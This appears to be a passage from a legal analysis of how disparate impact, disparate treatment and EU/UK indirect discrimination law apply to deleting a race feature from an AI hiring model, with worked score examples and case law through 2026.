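Under United States disparate impact law, an applicant rejected by the ablated hiring model can sue if she can show that it rejects people from her group at a higher rate than other applicants. She doesn't have to show that anyone meant to discriminate or that the network still estimates her group. Once she has shown the disparity, the employer has to justify using the model. Deleting *F* helps the employer, but in the hiring example the remaining disparity is large enough that the employer would still have to justify the model.

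### The test under Title VII

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main federal law against discrimination at work. The Supreme Court first interpreted it to cover disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two general tests for its better jobs. In North Carolina, 34 per cent of white men had finished high school, compared with 12 per cent of Black men. The company could not show that either requirement measured the ability to do the jobs, so the Court held both unlawful, regardless of the company's intent.

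Congress wrote the test into the statute in 1991, and it now stands in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) gives the steps in order:

1. The plaintiff shows that an employment practice causes a disparate impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
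3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an available alternative that has less disparate impact and serves its legitimate needs.

At the second step, the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989) required an employer only to produce some evidence of a business justification, which the plaintiff then had to disprove. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 instead puts the burden of proof on the employer. For the third step, Congress referred courts to the law "as it existed on June 4, 1989", the day before the *Wards Cove* decision.

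A plaintiff must normally link the disparity to each practice she challenges, but if the elements of a decision process are "not capable of separation for analysis", the court may treat the whole process as one practice. The hiring model's elements are easy to separate, because an expert can hold the neighbourhood index constant and recalculate who gets an interview. Separating the elements is harder in a language model that reads a whole résumé, so a court would probably treat that model as a single practice. Ablation could help separate some of them, because a change in selection rates after a feature is deleted links part of the disparity to that feature.

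An employer can be liable for a skewed screening step even if later steps balance the final result. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54 per cent of Black candidates and 80 per cent of white candidates passed a written exam for promotion. The state then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the white ones, but the Supreme Court still let the Black candidates who had failed the exam sue. If an edited model decides who gets an interview, the interview rates for each group matter even if the final hires are balanced.

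### The four-fifths guideline

Title VII doesn't specify how large a disparity has to be to count as disparate impact. In 1978, federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact.

Suppose the employer sets the cut-off for each score at the advantaged group's median, so that half of advantaged applicants get interviews.

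| Score | Disadvantaged applicants interviewed | Ratio of selection rates |
|---|---|---|
| Original, *Q* + 2*F* + 0.5*R* | 24.0% | 0.48 |
| Ablated, *Q* + 0.5*R* + 1 | 32.7% | 0.65 |
| Qualification only, *Q* | 40.1% | 0.80 |
| Corrected, *Q* + 0.5*R* − *A* | 41.2% | 0.82 |
| Mean-erased, 0.6*Q* − 0.3*R* + 22 | 50.0% | 1.00 |

The ablated model falls well short of four-fifths, even though it passes the name-swap test perfectly. Ranking by qualification alone only just reaches it.

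These ratios depend heavily on the cut-off. If the employer interviews only the top 10 per cent of advantaged applicants, the ratio for qualification alone drops to 0.63. If it interviews 90 per cent of them, the ratio for the ablated score rises to 0.89, which meets the guideline, although disadvantaged applicants are then twice as likely as advantaged ones to be rejected.

An edit can therefore improve the ratio just by making a model more lenient. If the employer in the example relaxed its cut-off and interviewed 67.0 per cent of advantaged applicants instead of 53.5 per cent, the ratio for the ablated score would rise from 0.67 to 0.74 without any change in applicants' scores. These percentages are Gemma-3 12B's overall acceptance rates before and after deletion.

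The number of applicants matters too. With 20 applicants in each group, interviewing ten from one and seven from the other gives a ratio of 0.70, but the difference could easily be chance. With 1,000 in each group, the qualification-only rates of 50 and 40.1 per cent give a ratio of 0.802, just above four-fifths, but differ by more than four standard errors. The guidelines allow exceptions to the four-fifths rule in both situations, and courts often look for a difference of two or three standard deviations instead of relying on the ratio. The rule is best understood as a rough guide to which practices to investigate.

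### The practice as the cause

The causal question in a disparate impact case is whether the practice causes the disparity. Causal fairness criteria concern whether group membership causes the decision, and the answers can differ.

We can answer the legal question in the hiring example by comparing the model with a lottery among the same applicants. A lottery would select both groups at the same rate, so the ablated score causes the difference. Schools and housing may explain why the groups have different records, but that isn't a defense for the employer. Duke Power was liable for requiring a high-school diploma even though it hadn't caused the gap in high-school completion.

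Suppose group membership affects nothing, but applicants from certain regions are both better qualified and more likely to belong to the advantaged group. A score based on qualification would be counterfactually fair, since changing an applicant's group would not change their record. It would still select the groups at different rates, and a plaintiff could challenge it. Conversely, when confounding explains the neighbourhood difference, the mean-erased score violates counterfactual fairness but selects both groups at the same rate, so a plaintiff could not establish the first step of a disparate impact claim.

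However, the practice must cause the disparity. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), which recognised disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, the Supreme Court called for "robust causality", so a racial imbalance alone does not make a defendant liable. If an employer has few employees from a disadvantaged group because few people from that group applied, it can't be held liable for its screening model on that basis.

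### Business necessity and permitted paths

Researchers on causal fairness, including Plečko and Bareinboim, often borrow the legal term "business necessity" for permitted paths. The term partly fits, because an employer that proves a skill matters for the job can normally keep selecting for it, even if the groups differ in that skill. In the hiring example, both the law and the causal criteria would allow the use of *Q* for this reason and require a justification for using *R*.

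Job-relatedness concerns the link between a variable and the job, whereas a causal path starts with the link between the group and the variable. Nobody in a Title VII case has to establish why one group has lower qualifications, but the employer must prove that the qualification matters for the job, and can't do so just by labelling it a business necessity. PopResume assumes that education is a business necessity, yet Duke Power failed to justify its diploma requirement.

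Courts have also varied in what they require employers to prove. Spiropoulos, in *Defining the Business Necessity Defense to the Disparate Impact Cause of Action*, recounts that the early cases after *Griggs* placed a heavy burden on employers and that later cases moved away from this. An employer may also have to justify its cut-off. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* concerns a Philadelphia transit authority whose applicants for police jobs had to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes. The appeals court had required the authority to show that its cut-off measured the minimum qualifications needed to do the job successfully. Under that standard, an employer could not defend interviewing only the top 10 per cent just by proving that *Q* predicts performance.

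Path-specific fairness has no equivalent of the third step in a disparate impact case. Suppose the employer shows that people who live nearby stay in the job longer, so neighbourhood is job related. A causal analyst who accepts that reason would permit the path through neighbourhood and stop there. At the third step, a plaintiff could still propose using commuting time instead of the neighbourhood index, and would win if this served the employer equally well with a smaller disparity.

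Path-specific fairness and disparate impact law also treat cancelling effects differently. The mean-erased score violates path-specific fairness if neighbourhood is a forbidden route, but it selects both groups equally, so a disparate impact claim over race would fail before business necessity became an issue. An employer also cannot use business necessity to justify a direct path from race to the decision, because Title VII does not allow it as a defence to intentional discrimination.

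### Deletion as a defence

An employer might respond to a lawsuit that it deleted the model's race feature and that swapping names no longer changes any decision. This may help show that it didn't intend to discriminate, but it doesn't answer a disparate impact claim. A paired test gives both groups the same qualifications and addresses, so its selection ratio for the ablated model is exactly 1.00, but the ratio among the real applicants in the example is 0.65.

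The published experiments on deletion also did not measure how often an edited model would select members of each group from a real applicant pool, which an employer would need to know. Karvonen and Marks used paired tests, and Marks and colleagues used balanced biographies.

Deletion can still remove the part of the disparity that is hardest to justify, which in the example is the point awarded for a name. The employer then has to defend only its use of qualification and neighbourhood, and it probably can't defend neighbourhood if *Q* contains everything the job requires.

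### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

Plaintiffs could also use deletion by offering the edited model as an alternative the employer should have adopted. To test this, suppose the employer interviews the top half of the whole pool and only *Q* matters for the job. Interviewees chosen at random would have an average qualification of 50.5.

| Score | Ratio of selection rates | Average *Q* of those interviewed |
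|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.57 | 52.76 |
| Ablated | 0.70 | 53.37 |
| Corrected | 0.84 | 53.38 |
| Qualification only | 0.82 | 53.72 |
| *Q* − 0.25*R* | 0.91 | 53.61 |
| Mean-erased | 1.00 | 53.35 |

The ablated model has a smaller disparity than the original and selects better-qualified people, so an employer would struggle to justify keeping the original. An employer using the ablated model would face the same problem, because ranking by qualification alone reduces the disparity further and selects even better-qualified people. Deleting the feature does not make the model easier to defend against other versions the employer could have built.

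Mean erasure removes the disparity completely. It lowers average qualification by only 0.02 points compared with the ablated model, but by 0.37 compared with ranking by *Q*. The score *Q* − 0.25*R* lies in between, with a loss of 0.11 points. The law doesn't specify how large a loss in qualification would mean that an alternative no longer serves an employer's legitimate needs. These last two scores penalise good neighbourhoods only because such neighbourhoods indicate the advantaged group, and the corrected score uses group membership directly. Whether employers may make such adjustments is a matter for disparate treatment law.

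Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that alternatives of this kind usually exist, because most prediction problems have many possible models that perform about equally well but treat individuals and groups differently. They conclude that companies should have a duty to search for a less discriminatory model before they deploy a model, since plaintiffs rarely have the data or access to do so. Lack of access seems to be an especially large obstacle to feature deletion, which requires the model's internal activations. An applicant can't edit a commercial model, and often the employer who pays for it can't either.

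A search for less discriminatory models can also help the defendant. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) presents a method for linear models that either finds a less discriminatory model with the same performance or certifies that none exists. A lender with such a certificate has a much stronger defence than one that tried a single edit, though the certificate covers only the type of model searched.

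Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2025) argue in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that no purely numerical definition can settle what counts as a less discriminatory alternative, and that courts will need a standard of reasonableness. They also caution that a model that looks both accurate and less discriminatory on existing data may be neither on new applicants. For an edited model, this means comparing selection rates and job performance on applicants whose data were not used to find the feature or choose the edit.

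### US law in December 2026

Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing disparate impact law, but Congress has not repealed it. On 23 April 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". An executive order cannot amend Title VII, so employees and job applicants can still bring disparate impact claims themselves.

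The agencies followed the order in different ways:

- The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which handles complaints under Title VII, told its staff in September 2025 to close charges based only on disparate impact. The people who filed them could still go to court.
- The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal funds in December 2025.
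- The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed in January 2026 to withdraw its disparate impact regulation under the Fair Housing Act and leave the issue to the courts.
- The Federal Trade Commission ended its enforcement of disparate impact claims in August 2026, according to Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

The largest legal change concerns lending. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in credit, and its implementing regulation, Regulation B, had recognised an "effects test" modelled on *Griggs* since 1977. On 22 April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a final rule removing that test. In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the agency argues that the Act has no wording about effects, unlike the statutes under which the Supreme Court has allowed disparate impact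 claims. Title VII, for example, covers practices that "adversely affect" someone's status as an employee. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the credit law allows such claims.

The rule still prohibits neutral criteria that serve as proxies if a lender designed or applied them with the intention of favouring or disadvantaging a group. If the ablated score were a credit score, its remaining use of neighbourhood would therefore violate the Act, as the CFPB reads it, only if someone could prove that intention.

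The rule took effect on 21 July 2026 and faces two lawsuits. Two non-profits and two fair-lending consultancies filed the first in Washington in May. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) answers the CFPB's textual argument by noting that the Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics, a phrase the Court also used in *Griggs*. It adds that Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the Act to intentional discrimination. The consultancies, one of which makes software for reducing bias in credit models, say they have already lost work because lenders are cutting back on testing.

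The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the last brief is due on 12 January 2027, and the case will probably reach the Supreme Court, which may well side with the CFPB. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed the second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October.

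In the meantime, lenders can still be liable for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and under many state laws, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026).

States have moved in the opposite direction from the federal government. California's regulations on automated decisions in employment took effect in October 2025. They make anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a discrimination claim or defence, along with the quality of the testing and the employer's response to the results. An employer there could present its deletion of the feature as evidence, but a test that only swapped names would be a weak defence against a disparate impact claim. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate impact rules in December 2025 that cover automated tools in employment, housing and credit.

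Since 2021, Colorado has barred insurers from using outside consumer data or algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate, which can include causing disproportionately bad outcomes for a protected group. The legislature postponed the state's broader 2024 artificial intelligence act, which was due to take effect in February 2026.

### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American case on automated hiring is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through the software company Workday and got none of them. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday rather than the employers.

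Judge Rita Lin let the disparate impact claims proceed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). She accepted that using algorithmic screening tools counted as a specific practice, even though the tools varied between employers, because the plaintiff, Mobley, had plausibly alleged a common component. She inferred a disparity from his rejections across many industries and employers and his allegations of biased training data. She was ruling only on what he had alleged, which he still has to prove.

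Lin also held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, since they had allegedly delegated the job of rejecting candidates to it. This matters for feature deletion because a vendor is more likely than an employer to have access to the model's activations. If vendors can be liable for a disparity, they have a reason to look for edits that reduce it.

Mobley's résumé listed his degree from Morehouse, one of the historically Black colleges that Karvonen and Marks used to signal race. Lin found it plausible that Workday's tools could infer Mobley's race from such information. Deleting a race feature might stop a model from using the college to infer race. But Mobley's disparate impact claim doesn't depend on that inference, and it would still stand after the deletion if the tools rejected Black applicants at a higher rate because of criteria the job didn't require.

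In May 2025, Lin allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants over forty. Workday objected that employers use its recommendations in different ways, but she thought common evidence could show whether the system has a disparate impact, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. In March 2026 she ruled that federal age discrimination law allows job applicants to bring disparate impact claims, HR Dive reported. In July she refused Workday an immediate appeal, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

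Claims under California law are also going ahead. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that the state's law can apply even to applicants who live elsewhere because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. The court also allowed one plaintiff to argue that the tools use medical leave and similar patterns as proxies for illness. An engineer who deleted only a "disability" feature would need to check whether those patterns still affected the score directly.

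### Indirect discrimination in the EU and the UK

The European equivalent of disparate impact is indirect discrimination. Under the EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000, it occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice would put people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage. The defendant can justify the practice by showing that it has a legitimate aim and that the means are appropriate and necessary. Britain's Equality Act 2010 similarly requires the practice to be "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". Neither law has a four-fifths guideline.

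In the UK, as in the United States, claimants don't have to explain why a practice disadvantages their group. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), minority candidates passed a civil service promotion test at about 40 per cent of the rate of white candidates, and nobody knew why. The Supreme Court held that the claimants only had to show that the test caused the disadvantage. People challenging an opaque model could rely on the same reasoning without finding any internal feature that represents race.

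In American law, the plaintiff has to show that a less discriminatory alternative exists. European law considers alternatives as part of proportionality, so an employer justifying a practice has to show that it is necessary, which is hard to do if a milder one would achieve the same aim. Even a necessary practice can fail the proportionality test if its harm outweighs its benefit.

The Court of Justice of the European Union applied this reasoning to a neighbourhood in *CHEZ* (2015). A Bulgarian electricity company had placed the meters in a mostly Roma district at least six metres above the ground, too high for residents to read, but below two metres elsewhere. The company said it wanted to prevent tampering. The Court accepted that aim as legitimate, but required the national court to consider whether other measures would work and whether the burden on every resident of the district was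 excessive.

An employer using the ablated hiring score would similarly have to explain what the neighbourhood index contributes that qualification does not, and why each extra point on the index should raise an applicant's score by half a point. Deleting *F* would not help the employer answer, because the weight on *R* was never part of that feature.

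## Disparate treatment: group information inside the model and in the edit

Deleting *F* is a weak defense against a disparate impact claim but a much better one against a disparate treatment claim. Title VII forbids employers to treat any individual worse "because of" race or sex, and the original hiring model awards points for what is in effect a guess about the applicant's group. But the ban also protects advantaged applicants, and engineers usually need group labels to find the feature, so an employer could be sued over how it removed the feature as well as for leaving it in.

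### A guess that nobody asked for

Nobody gave the hiring model a group label or told it to infer one. Whether its use of *F* counts as disparate treatment depends largely on whether "because of" refers to causes or to motives.

The applicant has a good case on causation. According to *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises federal agencies on the law, "because of" means that the decision would have been different without the person's race (but-for causation). The original model rejects the applicant in the example, who would have got an interview with the other group's name.

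The same opinion also calls Title VII's ban "motive-based", and a model can satisfy one description without the other. A network has no motives, and the engineers who trained it may not have known that *F* existed. In a 1979 case about hiring preferences for veterans, the Supreme Court held that a discriminatory purpose means choosing a policy at least partly because of its effect on a group, and that foreseeing the effect is not enough. An employer could argue that it chose the model only because the model predicted job performance.

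That reply is weaker once somebody has found the feature. If an engineer reports that overwriting *F* changes who gets an interview, and the employer keeps using the model unchanged, the employer knows that it is favouring people whose records look advantaged. Knowing this is not the same as intending it, but a court might infer purpose from a refusal to make an easy correction, especially as the deletion in the example raises the average qualification of the people interviewed. Merely finding group information in the activations would be much weaker evidence, since Chen and Xiao's models could often identify applicants' backgrounds without any detectable effect on screening.

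A but-for test must also specify what else changes with the group. If qualification and neighbourhood change too, as counterfactual fairness requires, group membership is a but-for cause of some rejections under every example score except the mean-erased one. On that reading, most disparate impact would also be disparate treatment. Courts normally compare people whose circumstances are otherwise the same, much as a paired test does. The ablated model passes the paired test, so the employer can answer the claim that the model acted on an inferred group. The employer would still be liable if it had chosen the neighbourhood index to exclude people.

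### When a proxy is direct discrimination

British law calls disparate treatment direct discrimination, and it gives motive a smaller role. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council gave people of pensionable age free entry to its swimming pool. Mr and Mrs James were both 61. Women reached pensionable age at 60 and men at 65, so she got in free and he had to pay. The Court of Appeal looked at the council's reason for the rule and found no sex discrimination, but the House of Lords disagreed. According to XpertHR's *Sex discrimination*, the Lords held that motive and intention are irrelevant and that the test is whether the council would have treated Mr James the same way but for his sex.

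Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth argue in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2022) that some common forms of algorithmic bias may be direct discrimination, though most lawyers have treated them as indirect. The distinction matters because an employer generally can't defend direct discrimination by race or sex as proportionate.

Deciding which proxies are close enough to the group is difficult. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) proposes two tests for EU law, which are whether a proxy can stand in for the protected characteristic and whether the system uses it. In the hiring example, the name always identifies the group and the original model adds a point for the advantaged name, which is close to *James*. Someone guessing the group from *F* alone would be right about 69 per cent of the time, and from neighbourhood alone about 60 per cent. Many disadvantaged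 applicants live in better neighbourhoods than many advantaged ones, so using neighbourhood looks like indirect discrimination.

If that is right, deletion achieves more in Britain than the remaining 2-point gap suggests, because it removes the influence of the name, for which the employer probably has no defence. The influence of neighbourhood remains, but the employer can at least try to justify it.

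But a British court might not accept the comparison with *James*, because the pension rules explicitly set different ages for men and women, whereas a network learns *F* from a mixture of cues. *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination* (Campbell and Smith, 2022) makes the comparison harder still by arguing that direct discrimination requires a decision-maker who regards the protected characteristic as a reason for the adverse treatment. The employer in the example doesn't, and it is unclear whether a weight inside a network could count as regarding anything as a reason.

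### Using group labels to remove the feature

Suppose the engineer deletes *F*, and an applicant from the advantaged group loses an interview he would have got under the original model. He could argue that the employer changed the model because of race.

The closest precedent is *Ricci v. DeStefano*. The city of New Haven gave its firefighters a promotion exam, saw that white candidates had done better than others, and discarded the results because it feared a disparate impact lawsuit. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, and that an employer may take such a step only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" for expecting to lose a disparate impact case. But the Court said that employers may consider how to design a test so that people of every race have a fair chance, as long as they do so before giving it.

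The timing of the edit therefore matters. An engineer who fits the edit on old or invented data before anyone applies is designing a test. But if the employer scores this year's applicants, dislikes the interview rates, edits the model and rescores the same people, those who lose their interviews are in much the same position as New Haven's white firefighters.

*Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) makes such lawsuits easier for advantaged applicants in parts of the country where appeals courts had required members of majority groups to meet an additional burden. The Supreme Court rejected that requirement because Title VII gives every individual the same protection.

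Since 1991, Title VII has also barred employers from adjusting the scores of employment-related tests, using different cut-offs or otherwise altering the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was mainly responding to "race norming", in which employment agencies reported how each candidate compared with others of the same race. In *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?*, Bent (2020) asks whether a machine-learning model that scores résumés counts as an "employment related test", and concludes that voluntary efforts to make algorithms fairer should survive both this ban and *Ricci*.

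Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, were more pessimistic. They expected courts to treat many fairness methods as affirmative action, and they read the university admissions cases as barring formal numerical weights for race, whatever the purpose. The Supreme Court tightened the limits on admissions in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), when it struck down programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina that took applicants' race into account. The ruling doesn't directly govern private employers, because it rests on the Constitution and on a law about organisations that receive federal funds. But Justice Gorsuch noted in a separate opinion that Title VII contains language corresponding to that law's.

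Kim (2022), in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, thinks this debate should start by asking whether a particular design choice discriminates against anyone. Defending a fairness method as affirmative action instead assumes that it discriminates against white people and needs a justification, which the law makes very hard to supply. In her view, removing a feature that causes bias does not discriminate, even if the designer had to consider race to find it. That seems persuasive for ablation, because Title VII never entitled an applicant to a point that he received only for his name.

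### Guidance and litigation in 2026

The Office of Legal Counsel takes a much stricter view. Its June 2026 opinion mainly attacks the federal guidelines on disparate impact, but it also states that even race-neutral actions are intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter the racial balance. Its support for this is limited to a sentence in an electoral district case, *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), about what follows when race plays a role in a government's decision, and Justice Alito's dissent from the Court's refusal to hear a school admissions case.

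In *Diversity by Facially Neutral Means*, Hellman argues for nearly the opposite rule. In her view, the Constitution separately prohibits treating people differently by race and government actors intending to harm. She thinks combining these prohibitions into a ban on neutral policies that aim at diversity is a mistake. On her account, an edit that applies the same rule to everyone would be constitutional unless its purpose was to harm a group.

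Federal agencies have moved towards the stricter view. On 30 June 2026, the EEOC withdrew its guidance on voluntary affirmative action, which had allowed temporary, flexible plans to remedy discrimination or open up traditionally segregated jobs. The 1979 and 1987 Supreme Court decisions that permit some such plans still stand, and the Justice Department's opinion doesn't bind the courts (Husch Blackwell, *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, 2026). A group of former EEOC leaders replied on 1 July that the opinion ignores how the *Ricci* majority had already reconciled the two halves of Title VII.

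A federal appeals court also narrowed employers' defenses in *Massey v. Borough of Bergenfield* (2026), writing that a preference for diversity is not a legitimate, non-discriminatory reason for an employment decision.

In April 2026, the Justice Department moved to join a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's artificial intelligence act, making an argument that would apply to how an edit is fitted as well as to its results. According to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*, the government objects that the act in effect makes companies use race and sex "when building and using" their models. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* describes this as a claim of compelled discrimination. The government is challenging a state's power to require this use of race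 and sex, so even a complete victory would not establish that an employer breaks Title VII by doing it voluntarily.

### The example scores

| Score | Group labels used to fit it | Applicant's own group used to score | Same record in the advantaged group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualification only, *Q* | No | No | Same score |
| Ablated, *Q* + 0.5*R* + 1 | Yes | No | Same score |
| Mean-erased, 0.6*Q* − 0.3*R* + 22 | Yes | No | Same score |
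| Corrected, *Q* + 0.5*R* − *A* | Yes | Yes | 1 point lower |

Of the three scores fitted with group labels, the ablated one should be the easiest to defend, because the ablation is meant to stop the model from acting on an inferred group, whichever group benefits. The models Karvonen and Marks edited favoured Black applicants and women, so the deletion worked against those groups, and nobody could plausibly call it racial balancing in their favour.

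The mean-erased score also applies one formula to everyone, but its purpose is to equalise the groups' average scores. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's standard, that purpose alone could make it intentional discrimination. Even if a court rejects that standard, the score's penalty for good neighbourhoods is a legal weakness. If an employer may not use addresses to screen out one group, *Ames* implies that it may not use them to hold back the other.

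The formula for the corrected score explicitly includes the applicant's group. If the employer interviews the top half of the pool, changing only the group on an applicant's record would change the decision for about 8.7 per cent of applicants. In the original model, changing only the name would change the decision for 6.8 per cent, so by this measure the correction increases the effect of group membership.

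The score still meets path-specific fairness, because the deduction offsets what advantaged applicants gain on average through neighbourhood. But disparate treatment law compares two people with the same record, and their scores differ only by the deduction. Dropping neighbourhood from the score doesn't always solve this problem, because that can also remove permitted influence. Keeping the permitted influence while cancelling the rest requires using each applicant's group, so the more exactly a score separates the two, the more openly it has to treat people differently by group.

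Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, makes the best argument for allowing such a score. She argues that the law restricts the use of race in algorithms less than many people assume. Purves and Davis (2023), in *Should Algorithms That Predict Recidivism Have Access to Race?*, explain that she distinguishes racial "tracks", in which an algorithm handles other information differently for each group, from racial thresholds, in which each group faces a different cut-off. She thinks only the thresholds amount to disparate treatment.

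The corrected score fits both descriptions. Written as *Q* + 0.5(*R* − 2*A*), it compares each applicant's neighbourhood with what is typical for their group, which sounds like a track. But the employer would interview exactly the same people if it ranked everyone by *Q* + 0.5*R* and set the cut-off 1 point higher for advantaged applicants. The 1991 ban covers both adjusted scores and different cut-offs, so if the model counts as an employment-related test, the ban probably applies under either description.

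The older affirmative action decisions don't help much either. They upheld temporary, flexible plans, and this deduction is permanent. The Office of Legal Counsel would allow race-based decisions, at most, to remedy specific instances of past discrimination, but the employer in the example didn't create the difference between neighbourhoods. In Britain, *James* would probably decide the matter against the employer, because its good motive would be irrelevant.

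### Sensitive data in the European Union

European engineers need permission to use group labels before they can fit an edit or test it on real applicants. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion and health, unless an exception applies. Sex is not one of these categories, so the restriction matters more for a race feature than for a gender feature.

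Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act originally allowed providers of high-risk AI systems, such as hiring software, to process special categories of data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) replaced that paragraph with a new Article 4a, which has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 4a keeps this permission and extends it to organisations that use high-risk systems, such as employers, and to providers and users of other AI systems, without obliging these additional groups to look for bias. It ties the permission to the GDPR's exception for a substantial public interest.

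The other duties on hiring systems have moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A linked proposal to amend EU data protection law was still pending in June, according to the European Disability Forum's *Briefing on the AI Omnibus* (2026).

Article 4a sets six conditions, and three of them bear directly on how an engineer can edit a model:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be inadequate for the task. Karvonen and Marks found their race and gender directions using invented scenarios, so a company that can do the same will struggle to justify using real applicants' ethnicity for that step. It has a better case when it measures interview rates in its real applicant pool.
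- Nobody else may receive or access the data. A vendor usually controls the model's activations while the employer has the applicants, so this condition seems to stop the employer from simply sending their ethnicity to the vendor.
- The company must delete the data once it has corrected the bias, or at the end of the retention period if that comes sooner. After fitting an ablation, the engineer needs to keep only a direction and a constant, and a mean erasure likewise needs only a fixed formula.

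The corrected score fits the last condition badly, because the employer would need to know every new applicant's group for as long as it used the score. Article 4a also only permits data processing, so an employer that met all six conditions could still lose a direct discrimination case over the score.
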